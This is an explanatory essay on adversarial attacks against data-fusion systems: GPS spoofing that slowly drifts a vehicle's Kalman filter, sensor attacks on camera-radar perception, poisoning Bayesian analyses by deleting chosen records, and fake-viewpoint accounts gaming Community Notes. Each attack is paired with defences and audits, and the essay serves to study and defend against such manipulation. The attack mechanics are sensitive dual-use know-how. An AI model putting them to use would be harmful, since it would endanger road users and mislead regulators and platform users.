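Outvoting also requires the sensors to have comparable weight, and in many systems they don't. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away things are. The researchers altered recorded camera data in eight ways, mostly kinds of blur, and radar data in three ways, by making distances wrong, removing points or adding false ones. They altered only one sensor's data at a time and left the other's intact.

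The table compares the strongest Gaussian blur with two of the strongest radar attacks. It shows the change in average detection precision for the first two systems and the change in average depth error for the other three. A fall in precision or a rise in error means worse performance.

| System | Camera blurred | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −3% | −4% |
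| CRN | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | +130% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | +417% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | +96% | +2% | +17% |

Moderate blur was often nearly as harmful as the strongest blur. Adding 10 per cent more radar points, all false, slightly improved the precision of both object detectors.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the systems. Camera images are denser than radar data, so the networks rely mainly on the images. Object detection systems commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This is a good defence against false radar points, since most of them match no proposal, but it also leaves the radar little power to correct the camera. If the camera misses a pedestrian, there may be no proposal for the pedestrian's radar points to match.

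The comparison is rough because there is no common scale for blur and lost radar points. The radar attacks were also fairly crude. An attacker might get more false radar points past the filter by placing them on an object the camera had already detected, which the study did not test. The study does show that unaltered radar data did not make up for a bad camera image in these five systems.

Whether a perception error causes a crash depends on the type of error and the situation. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights and injected errors in 9,661 of them. Phantom objects, missed objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in what the car perceived brought it closer to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise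 those odds. That result covers only one type of intersection, and a drift in the car's estimate of its own position can be more serious.

### How a Kalman filter estimates position

A self-driving car may combine three sources to work out where it is. GPS gives an absolute position. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. A LiDAR locator compares laser scans of the surroundings with a detailed map. The usual way to fuse them is a Kalman filter. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this method in 14 of 18 papers on the subject from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

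The filter keeps an estimate of the position and of how uncertain that estimate is. It first predicts the new position from the old one and the measured motion. When a GPS or LiDAR reading arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction it moves is the gain, K. For a position along a line,

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

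K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the reading's error. The gain is therefore large when the prediction is uncertain or the reading is precise.

Most filters also have a gate, which discards a reading that is too far from the prediction, or gives it less weight. A common rule rejects the reading if the squared difference, divided by P + R, exceeds 3.84. This is the residual test from the power grid, with the same threshold as in the two-meter example. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.7 metres for the prediction and 1.4 metres for GPS. The gain is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 1.96), which is 0.2, and the gate rejects GPS readings more than about 3 metres from the prediction.

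### A drift that stays inside the gate

If a false GPS signal suddenly puts this vehicle 40 metres from its true position, the gate rejects it. Suppose instead that the false signal always stays 2 metres ahead of the filter's estimate. About one genuine reading in five differs from the estimate by more than that, so the filter accepts the false reading and moves the estimate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres. The next false reading is 2 metres beyond the new estimate and moves it another 0.4 metres. After 100 readings the estimate is 40 metres off, and no alarm has been raised. The gate fails because it compares each reading with an estimate that earlier false readings have already moved.

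An accurate second sensor can limit this error. Suppose each false GPS reading adds 0.4 metres of error, and a LiDAR reading then removes 20 per cent of the accumulated error. The error levels off at 2 metres, where each LiDAR reading removes as much as each false GPS reading adds. With five LiDAR readings for each GPS reading, the error never exceeds about 0.6 metres.

Now suppose there is one LiDAR reading per GPS reading, but the LiDAR is having trouble matching its scans to the map, so its gain falls to 5 per cent. The gate for LiDAR readings widens to about 6.1 metres to allow for larger errors, but the error in the estimate now grows towards 8 metres instead of 2. It passes 6.1 metres at the twenty-ninth false reading, and the gate begins to reject the genuine LiDAR readings as outliers. Nothing then counteracts the false signal, and the estimate drifts by 0.4 metres per reading, as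 it did with GPS alone.

Shen and colleagues found this reversal in real software and named it the take-over effect. They studied the localisation program of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system then used in taxis in China. The program combined all three sources and was accurate to about 5 centimetres. The researchers replayed recorded sensor data, replaced the GPS positions with false ones, and searched for the largest error an attacker could cause within ten seconds.

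Combining the sensors usually protected the car by keeping the error small. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off the pavement, and even the best attack could not cause an error that large in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows. When the researchers used artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres, because five LiDAR corrections arrived between one GPS reading and the next.

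In 14 per cent of the windows from the real drive, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. Later in these windows, the filter was rejecting the LiDAR. GPS took over mainly when the filter's estimate was relatively uncertain and the LiDAR locator was also reporting high uncertainty. GPS then had the lowest reported uncertainty, so the filter gave it the most weight.

An attacker can't choose when such a period occurs but can wait for one. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that looks for a vulnerable period and rapidly increases the false offset. They tested it on six recorded drives, allowing two minutes for each attempt. With the best settings for each drive, the attack produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent. An attacker would not know the best settings beforehand,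 but with settings found through earlier trials, the success rates still averaged 84.2 and 80.7 per cent respectively.

These figures assume an attacker who follows the car and continuously measures its true position. They come from recorded data, and the researchers did not transmit false signals to a moving car. They also describe only one program, as it was in 2020. But any filter that weights sources by their stated confidence has the same weakness, because it will rely more on a false source when the genuine ones report less confidence.

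### False satellite signals at sea and in the air

Ships and aircraft regularly encounter false satellite signals, mostly as a side effect of war. Armed forces transmit them to confuse drones and missiles, and civilian receivers nearby pick them up. This is called spoofing. The false signals imitate real ones, so a receiver calculates the wrong position, whereas jamming drowns out the real signals so that the receiver can't calculate a position at all.

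Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that after the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region on 28 February 2026. That count comes from the shipping-intelligence firm Windward. Some ships' systems showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 7 March, Windward's count had passed 1,650, according to Shukla (2026), in *GPS Jamming Explained*. The totals depend on how affected ships are counted. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data company, recorded 655 between the start of the war and 3 March.

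The problem extends beyond the Gulf. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports on a Georgia Tech study in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) and links it to the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025.

The longest series of figures for aircraft comes from IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects recorded data from more than 300 operators. GPS losses rose from 28 per thousand flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025. These figures count lost signals and do not measure spoofing directly, though IATA was developing a measure for that. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports another count, by the researcher Benoit Figuet, of around 900 flights a day affected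 by some form of GPS interference.

Few of these incidents look like the slow drift described above. When a ship's reported position jumps to a distant airport, its crew can tell that something is wrong. The incidents are good evidence that false signals reach civilian receivers and that onboard systems often accept them, but they do not show that anyone has gradually steered a self-driving car off a road.

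### How one false position spreads

On an aircraft, a false GPS position rarely affects only the navigation display, because many other systems use GPS for position or time. A briefing from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, shows spoofing affecting the clock, the weather radar, the emergency locator transmitter and the ground proximity warning, among others, and describes the effect as "multiple interconnected failures" (ICAO, 2026).

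The ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database. If a false signal places the aircraft near a mountain, the system can issue a pull-up warning while the aircraft is flying safely at cruising altitude. IATA notes that the system may also give no warning when it should. In 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reported that some pilots had reacted to false pull-up warnings. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) lists climbs that crews had not coordinated with air traffic control as one side effect of interference.

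Frequent false warnings also make true ones less effective. Ron Hay, president of the international federation of airline pilots, told Hunt that pilots were becoming used to the warnings and might lose trust in critical safety systems. A pull-up warning in these areas now has a lower likelihood ratio, because it often sounds when there is no terrain ahead. But a pilot who ignores a true warning may have only seconds left to correct the mistake.

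A spoofed aircraft can also send a false position to controllers and other aircraft, because most airliners broadcast their GPS position. This broadcast is one of the sources in the fused display that controllers use, though radar still gives them an independent position. Ships have a similar system, the Automatic Identification System, which exists partly to prevent collisions. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed ship passes its false position to nearby vessels, port authorities, insurers and tracking services, which can create "ghost ships" that appear real to other crews.

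A pilot who checks the map, the terrain warning and the synthetic view of the landscape may find that all three agree, but they agree because they share one GPS receiver. Treating that agreement as confirmation is double counting. Some of the backups can also depend on GPS. Many aircraft use it to correct the slow drift of their inertial navigation, which can carry a false position into the inertial system. The flight computer may also choose which ground radio beacons to tune to based on its estimate of the aircraft's position, so a false position can lead it to select the wrong ones.

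The effects can outlast the false signal. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. By then, an aircraft may be hundreds of kilometres from the transmitter, where the crew has no obvious reason to suspect the instruments.

### Defences and how well they work

One response to slow drift is to tighten the gate. In the example, an attacker who stays just inside the 3-metre gate can move the estimate by at most 0.6 metres per reading, and halving the gate halves that limit. But the filter then rejects many more genuine readings, and a filter that has already drifted may reject the readings that would correct it.

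A better check averages the differences between reading and prediction over many readings. Without an attack, these differences fall on both sides of zero, and the average of 25 would usually lie within about 0.6 metres of it. The false signal in the example is always 2 metres to the same side, so it would stand out. An attacker could respond by staying only 0.2 metres ahead of the prediction on average, which would probably pass. If no other sensor corrected the estimate, it would still move by 4 metres in 100 readings, roughly the width of a traffic lane. The check therefore does not rule out the attack, but it makes it ten times slower, which gives other sensors longer to reveal it.

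Other sensors are most useful when the attacker's signal can't reach them. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a camera to measure a car's sideways position in its lane and compared this with the position on a detailed map. If they disagree, the system treats GPS as suspect and switches to an estimate that combines several sources. They report timely detection and more accurate positions in a driving simulator and on public driving data. The method suits the attack Shen and colleagues studied, which pushes a car sideways. It should help less against an error along a straight road, because the car's sideways position in its lane would look the same.

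For perception, Zhou and colleagues propose that a system should continuously estimate how reliable each sensor is, compare the sensors with one another, and give less weight to one that appears to be failing. They did not test this design. They point out that a disagreement between camera and radar does not show which of them is wrong, so they suggest also comparing each sensor's readings with what the system would predict from the preceding moments. This might catch a phantom pedestrian who suddenly appears 20 metres ahead, which a comparison between sensors would miss if the attacker had put matching evidence in both. A third independent sensor can help identify which of the two is wrong, but only if the attacker has not affected it too.

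In aviation, the immediate defences are mostly procedures. IATA recommends that crews check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and air traffic control. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the American guidance also stresses cross-checking, partly because some effects continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. The controller's radar is especially valuable because it measures the aircraft's position from the ground.

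Crews can also disconnect GPS from some systems before they enter an affected area. However, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) warned that disconnecting it from the flight computer does not protect the terrain warning system or the weather radar, which receive GPS separately. The FAA also noted in slides published in 2024 that an aircraft may be unable to identify a false signal or deselect it.

All this checking takes attention, often at a busy time. Franklin (2026) observes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's community of air operators, that crews may not know at first whether they are dealing with a technical fault, a problem with their own aircraft or interference across the whole area. In July 2026, EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin with new training requirements and standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference. The phrases should help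 controllers recognise when several crews are reporting the same problem.

Changes to equipment will take longer. EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, say individual technical fixes for every aircraft type are not possible in the short term. Standards groups are writing requirements for receivers that recover once they leave an affected area, and have begun evaluating antennas with several elements, which can reduce reception from the direction of an interfering transmitter. The action plan also calls for better use of existing ground beacons. Kassas and other researchers are working on ways to determine position from radio signals not intended for navigation, including those of communication satellites. An attacker would then have to imitate several unrelated systems consistently, which is harder than imitating GPS alone.

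## A radon survey: data assumed not to have been selected

An adversary can lead a statistical survey to a false conclusion using only true records, by controlling which ones the analyst receives. Attacks on a power grid or a car, by contrast, supply false readings. In the simplest case, the adversary passes on only the three favourable reports out of ten. When a model combines hundreds of records in complicated ways, it is harder to see which ones to remove, but a computer can find them.

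A Bayesian analysis of a survey is a fusion system in which each record is a report. Its model usually describes how the data arise but not how someone might have selected them. An analyst who uses such a model treats the available records as if they were all the records collected.

### The weighted posterior

Let θ stand for everything the analyst does not know, such as the average radon level in each county, and let x₁ to xₙ be the records. The ordinary posterior is

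posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ)

where p(xᵢ | θ) is the probability of record i if θ is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe an attack by giving each record a whole-number weight, which becomes an exponent:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

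A weight of 1 leaves a record unchanged, a weight of 0 deletes it by turning its factor into 1, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The attack budget B limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, so |w₁ − 1| + … + |wₙ − 1| can't exceed B. The attacker looks for the weights within this budget that bring the posterior closest to a chosen target.

In that study the attacker had to specify the entire target posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removes this requirement, so the attacker can target a single average or a decision. An analyst who picks the action with the highest expected utility uses the posterior only to calculate each action's expected utility. To change the decision between two actions, the attacker only has to reverse which one has the higher expected utility.

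A narrow target is easier to reach, but the attack may also change other estimates. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two correlated predictors, an attack on the first coefficient alone, with a budget of 100, moved it from about 2 to 0 and also moved the second from about −0.8 to 0.7. When the attack also tried to preserve the rest of the posterior, the second coefficient stayed near −0.6, but the first fell only to about 0.5. An analyst with a rough idea of the second coefficient might therefore notice the narrower attack.

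### Finding the influential records

There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose seven records out of 919, so an attacker can't try them all. But a short formula gives the effect of a small change in any record's weight. If h(θ) is the quantity under attack, then

rate of change of the average of h(θ) as wᵢ increases = Cov(h(θ), log p(xᵢ | θ))

The covariance is taken over the posterior. It is positive if the values of θ that make h large also tend to make record i more probable, in which case deleting the record should lower the estimate of h. If the record is about equally probable whatever the value of h, the covariance is near zero and deleting the record hardly changes the estimate.

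For example, suppose ten readings of some level average 5, and one of them is 14. If the errors are normal with a known variance and the prior is flat, the covariance is the reading's distance from the average divided by the number of readings: (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. Deleting the reading should then lower the estimate by about 0.9. The actual drop is 1, from 5 to 4, because the formula uses the slope when all ten readings have full weight, and that slope changes as the deleted reading's weight falls to zero.

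Analysts usually approximate a complicated posterior by drawing thousands of random values of θ from it. The attacker can estimate the covariances from the same kind of draws, so the method works on any model the analyst can fit this way.

The simplest attack ranks the records once and changes the top B. But each deletion alters the posterior, so the original ranking becomes outdated. Better attacks recalculate the covariances after each change, or gradually adjust all the weights, allowing fractional values, and round them at the end.

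### Seven homes out of 919

Naveiro and colleagues used a real radon survey of 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties to test an attack on a decision. Each record gives the home's county, its radon level and whether the surveyors measured it in the basement or on the first floor. The survey also gives the uranium concentration in each county's soil.

In the scenario, a regulator must decide whether to require radon remediation in a new home in Lake County before anyone has measured the home's radon level. Remediation costs 2,000. The regulator values the harm to health at 700 for each picocurie per litre of radon in the basement, up to a maximum of 50,000. With all 919 records, the expected health cost is about 2,188, so the regulator should require remediation.

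A developer who wants to avoid this expense can delete records before the regulator sees them. To make the attack harder to notice, the researchers did not let the developer delete any records from Lake County. Deleting the records of seven homes, two in Carver County, two in Marshall, and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis, was still enough to change the regulator's decision. The remaining 912 records were all genuine and unaltered, but the expected health cost fell to about 1,976, below the cost of remediation, so the regulator's best action became to do nothing.

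### How deletions in one county affect another

The attack works because the model shares information between counties. Some counties have only two or three measured homes, too few for a reliable average, so the model combines each county's readings with a statewide line that predicts radon from soil uranium. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

If the line and the variances are known, the county's own average gets a weight of n/(n + r), where n is its number of homes. The ratio r is the variance between homes in the same county divided by the variance of counties around the line. If r is 10, a county with five homes gets one third of its estimate from its own readings and two thirds from the line. Anyone who can move the line can therefore change that county's estimate without changing its records. For example, deleting low readings where uranium is high and high readings where it is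 low would make the line steeper, and so lower the prediction for counties with little uranium.

Naveiro and colleagues split the effect on Lake County into two parts, using a simplified calculation that starts from a cost of 2,165. A lower predicted level for the county reduced the cost by about 173, and a smaller estimated spread between homes reduced it by another 46. The spread matters because the model works with the logarithm of radon, while the health cost depends on radon itself. Levels of 1 and 9 have the same average logarithm as levels of 3 and 3, but their ordinary average is 5 instead of 3. Both effects were probably necessary, since subtracting only 173 from the full estimate of 2,188 would leave 2,015.

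The deletions did not lower the expected cost everywhere. In Carver County, the two homes removed had low radon levels, and the expected cost rose. A regulator who looked only for missing high readings could therefore overlook part of the attack.

### How close the decision was

The researchers chose Lake County because its expected cost was not far above the threshold. The attacker had to lower it by 188, or just under 9 per cent. If one ignores the cap on health costs, the expected radon level fell from about 3.1 to 2.8 picocuries per litre, and the decision changes at about 2.9. With six deletions, the estimated difference between the two costs was 0.0, with a simulation error of about 2, so the attacker needed a seventh to get clearly past the threshold. A county with an expected cost of 4,000 would presumably require many more deletions.

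The easiest decisions to reverse are also those where a reversal does the least harm by the decision-maker's own measure. If the original estimate is right, leaving the home untreated costs an expected 188 more than treating it. The loss is small for one home, but the same estimate applies to every new basement in the county, and the losses would add up if the regulator used it for all of them.

### Attacks on other data sets

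Other experiments attacked estimated effects that were not near a decision threshold. Naveiro and colleagues used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse to study whether frequently flooded soil contains more zinc. Carreau and colleagues used two datasets. In the Boston housing data, the attacker wanted to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. The other dataset came from a trial in Mexico that tested whether access to small loans raised business profits. The attacker could only delete records in the Meuse study, but could also repeat them in the other two datasets.

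| Data | Changes made | Effect under attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meuse soil | 20 to 152 records (13%) | Frequent flooding on zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Boston housing | 30 to 404 records (7%) | Number of rooms on price | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mexican microcredit | 20 to 16,560 records (0.12%) | Access to loans on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |

In the Meuse study, the 95 per cent credible interval for the flooding effect (the range that contains it with 95 per cent probability, according to the posterior) was 0.18 to 0.66 before the attack and −0.21 to 0.30 after it, so the data no longer showed whether flooding went with more zinc or less. This was one of the most effective of several runs with that budget. A regulator who knew how many samples the surveyors had collected would also probably notice a loss as large as 13 per cent.

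Looking for unusual values would have been a poor way to predict the deletions. When the researchers deleted the 20 sites that each seemed, on their own, to support a flooding effect most strongly, the median estimate fell only to 0.27 and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of those sites were among the 20 deleted in the successful attack. The choice of sites in that attack also depended on how they interacted with the other predictors and with their neighbours on the map.

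The Boston attack followed a more obvious pattern. It deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, and it repeated an outlier that had many rooms and a middling price. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an analyst who checked that coefficient would have found nothing wrong.

The Mexican result is the most striking, because changing about one record in 800 reversed the apparent effect of the loans. The new credible interval, from 0.02 to 12.43, narrowly excluded zero, and a policymaker might have expanded the programme because of it. A large number of records gives less protection when the outcomes vary widely. Carreau and colleagues showed this with simulated data sets of 100 records in which the true slope was 0.3. Changing ten records had almost no effect when there was little noise, but it reduced the average estimate of the slope to about 0.05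 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

### What the attacker must know

All these experiments use real data but assume a hypothetical white-box attacker. To attack the radon decision, the developer must know the data, the model, and how the regulator values health and remediation. A public body may well publish its model and these valuations, but it is much harder to obtain the individual records and remove some before the analysis.

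Knowing the analyst's exact prior seems to matter less. Carreau and colleagues prepared attacks on the Boston data under three priors and tested each attack on analysts using each prior. In all nine combinations, the estimated effect of the number of rooms fell from just over 3 to between 0.5 and 0.9. A much more confident prior, centred on 3, kept the estimate between about 1.4 and 1.6. It helped because its centre was close to the estimate from the full data. An equally confident prior centred on a wrong value would have held the estimate near that value.

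An analyst can search for repeated records, although real data sets often contain genuine duplicates. Deleted records leave nothing in the file to search for. Incomplete records had been removed from the radon data before the analysis, so a total of 912 homes would look no more suspicious than 919. To detect the deletion, the regulator would need information from outside the file, such as a list of the surveyed homes kept where the developer could not alter it.

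### Half-truths

Sometimes the analyst can see that something is missing but misunderstands why. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies an observer who sees some yes-or-no facts about the present and uses them to predict the future. An attacker who knows all the facts can hide up to k of them. The observer reasons correctly from the visible facts but does not realise that anyone chose which ones to hide, and so uses the ordinary prior probability for each hidden fact. The paper proves that this can make the observer's beliefs arbitrarily wrong, even though every visible fact is true.

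Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts are sound, and each part has a 1 per cent chance of being defective. The seller has a test report for every part and hides the only one that shows a defect. A buyer who sees the other 19 reports and assumes the last one was lost will estimate a 99 per cent chance that the machine works, when the chance is actually zero.

A suspicious buyer can treat a missing report as evidence of a defect. If the seller hides every report of a defect, and 1 per cent of the good reports get lost, a missing report is 100 times as probable for a defective part as for a sound one. If the odds of a defect were 1 to 99 beforehand, this likelihood ratio makes them about even. The buyer needs a model that includes the seller's choice, but no new data. The same reasoning applies whenever an interested party controls what somebody sees, including which documents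 an AI search assistant retrieves.

Estornell and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing which facts to hide can always come within even a polynomial factor of the best choice. This gives the observer little security, because it concerns the worst cases. An attacker can find the best choice quickly when each hidden fact shifts the prediction by an amount that does not depend on the others. For predictions that depend on how many of the facts are true, the researchers combined two approximate methods that performed well in their experiments.

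### The same calculation as an audit

An analyst can use the attacker's calculation to find out how few records a conclusion depends on. Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed such an audit for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They were more concerned with ordinary problems than with adversaries. For example, surveyors cannot find some people, and a policy may apply to a population slightly different from the one studied. The audit gives each record an influence score, which measures how the result responds to a small change in the record's weight. It uses these scores to predict the result of removing the most influential records, adding more records to the removal until the predicted result crosses a chosen line, such as zero. The analyst then repeats the analysis without those records to check the prediction.

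They applied it to the same Mexican trial, using ordinary regression. The estimated effect of the loans was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimate to 0.4, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03. Removing the one household also reduced the standard error to 3.19, so that household had accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the estimate's variance.

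The original result was not statistically significant, so its sign was always in doubt. But a significant result can be fragile too. Let Δ be the change that would reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the noise, defined so that the standard error is σ/√N for N records. Removing a given share of the records can reverse the conclusion, according to the audit's approximation, if

Δ/σ ≤ T

where T depends on the share removed and on the distribution of the influence scores. For a share of 1 per cent and normally distributed scores, T is about 0.027. Suppose Δ/σ is 0.02. With 10,000 records, the estimate is two standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call significant. With a million records it is 20 standard errors from zero, and hardly anyone would doubt it. In both cases 0.02 is less than 0.027, so removing the right 1 per cent would reverse the sign. More data reduce the standard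 error, but they do not change Δ/σ.

In the larger study, however, the attacker would have to remove 10,000 records instead of 100. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) proved in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that size does protect ordinary regression against an attacker who can remove only a small number of records. The greatest possible effect of the removals shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, provided that the share removed also shrinks towards zero, the records are independent, extreme values are rare and the predictors are not nearly redundant. This is consistent with the earlier result, which holds the share fixed.

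Azar and colleagues then looked at why some real studies had failed the audit. In a trial of cash transfers, many of the influential records had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and a few were more than 20 above it. In a study of satellite images of lights at night, the influential records came from only a few countries and years, so they were not independent. The researchers refitted both with the Huber loss, which gives large residuals less weight than squaring them does. Reversing the results then required removing about two to six times as many records from the cash-transfer data, and over 50 per cent more from the night-light data. Broderick and colleagues had found that trimming the extreme outcomes from the cash-transfer data did not necessarily make the results more robust, so the way an analyst deals with outliers seems to matter.

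The audit can also make a result look safer than it is, because it ranks the records only once. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the audit to gene-expression studies, notes that the approximation is most accurate when the removed set is small. Naveiro and colleagues note that their simplest attack, when limited to deletions and a single average, is essentially the same calculation as the audit. In the Meuse study, that attack failed to bring the flooding effect to zero even with 40 deletions, while the better attacks came close with 20. A conclusion is certainly fragile if the audit finds a small set of records that reverses it and a second analysis confirms the reversal, but a more thorough search might still find such a set when the audit does not.

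Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying fragile results elsewhere, not discarding them. A regulator worried about tampering can usefully compare the number of records the audit finds with the number that somebody could have removed unnoticed. But the audit uses only the records that remain. If the regulator ran it on the 912 homes left after the radon attack, it would probably show that a few more deletions could change the decision back, because the attack left a margin of only 24. That would be a good reason to check the survey's original records, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with them.

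## Community Notes: past ratings assumed to show a rater's viewpoint

Community Notes lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter. One volunteer writes a note, usually a sentence or two with a supporting link, and others rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. An algorithm combines the ratings to decide whether everyone sees the note under the post. The sources in this fusion system are people, so an adversary can become a source by signing up. To join, an account needs six months of activity, a verified phone number and no record of breaking X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

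The programme started in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) counted about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people by December 2025 in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. Other companies have adopted the idea, and Meta's Community Notes now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

At first, Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful, so a coordinated group could get a note shown by supplying enough votes. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (2022) introduced a bridging algorithm that instead selects notes supported by people who usually disagree. They tested the change with surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22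 per cent for notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule. A later survey used a lower minimum score than notes need to appear publicly and found a reduction of about 26 per cent.

### How the model separates quality from viewpoint

The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. Leniency is how readily a person rates notes Helpful. A viewpoint is a single positive or negative number that usually reflects political orientation. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. A computer estimates leniency, viewpoints and quality scores for all raters and notes at once by searching for the values that bring the predictions closest to the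 actual ratings. A note normally needs a quality score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

The search also penalises large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the best fit uses viewpoint to explain ratings where possible and uses quality only to explain the rest.

Once the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line. The line relates each rater's viewpoint to their rating minus the global average and their leniency. Its slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality. If the global average and a rater's leniency are both 0.17, a Helpful rating becomes 0.66 and a Not Helpful rating becomes −0.34.

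Suppose 100 people, all with a viewpoint of −0.5, rate a note Helpful. A flat line at 0.66 would fit these ratings and give the note a high quality. A steep line that is high on the left and low on the right would also fit them, and the 2022 penalties favor this line, which gives the note a quality of only about 0.28. If the penalties grow with the number of ratings, adding more people with the same viewpoint does not raise the quality. With equal penalties, raters with this one viewpoint could have raised it to about 0.5 on their own.

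Now suppose that ten people with a viewpoint of +0.5 also rate the note Helpful. The steep line would fit their ratings poorly, so the best line becomes flatter and the quality rises to 0.48. This is above the threshold, which the note could not reach with supporters from the first side alone, however many there were.

### Fabricated consensus

Those ten ratings carry so much weight because the ten people appear to be opponents of the other hundred, and the only evidence for that is how they rated other notes. Meta likewise tells users that past ratings are one clue to whether contributors have different views. This inference is reasonable when raters are honest, but raters control their own rating histories. One group can run accounts whose past ratings suggest opposite viewpoints and have them all support the same note. The agreement then has a single origin, as with copied news reports,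 but it counts for more because the accounts appeared to disagree beforehand.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has said that Community Notes rests on the assumption that contributors are diverse, independent and rate in good faith. It warned that this assumption may fail where someone has repeatedly shown they can coordinate large numbers of accounts, and advised Meta to leave countries with a history of such networks out of Community Notes.

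New accounts raise a related problem. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty pulls a rater's estimated viewpoint towards zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it well. The model therefore treats a newcomer as politically neutral. It can't attribute a neutral rater's rating to viewpoint, so the rating mostly affects the estimate of the note's quality.

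An attacker also needs to know roughly what viewpoints the algorithm assigns to the accounts and notes. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so anyone can run the algorithm and estimate these values. The attacker therefore has nearly white-box access, but can't see the latest ratings.

### How many ratings it takes to move a note

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, measured how far a fabricated consensus could move real notes. They ran everything offline, without manipulating any notes on X. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. Three of the four also helped write the 2022 paper. They had an interest in the product's reputation, but they reported a serious weakness in it, and outsiders can check the work against X's public code and data.

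The researchers first tested whether accounts could get the algorithm to assign them chosen viewpoints. They added 100 simulated accounts to the January 2025 data, with intended viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 existing notes roughly as a person with its intended viewpoint would. The algorithm then assigned the accounts viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, so the deception largely worked.

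They separately estimated how many extra ratings would lift each note less than two weeks old above 0.40. They left out older notes because X locks their status. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. In one column, the extra raters can hold only the viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, and in the other they can hold any in the wider range found among real users.

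| Quality score before the attack | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
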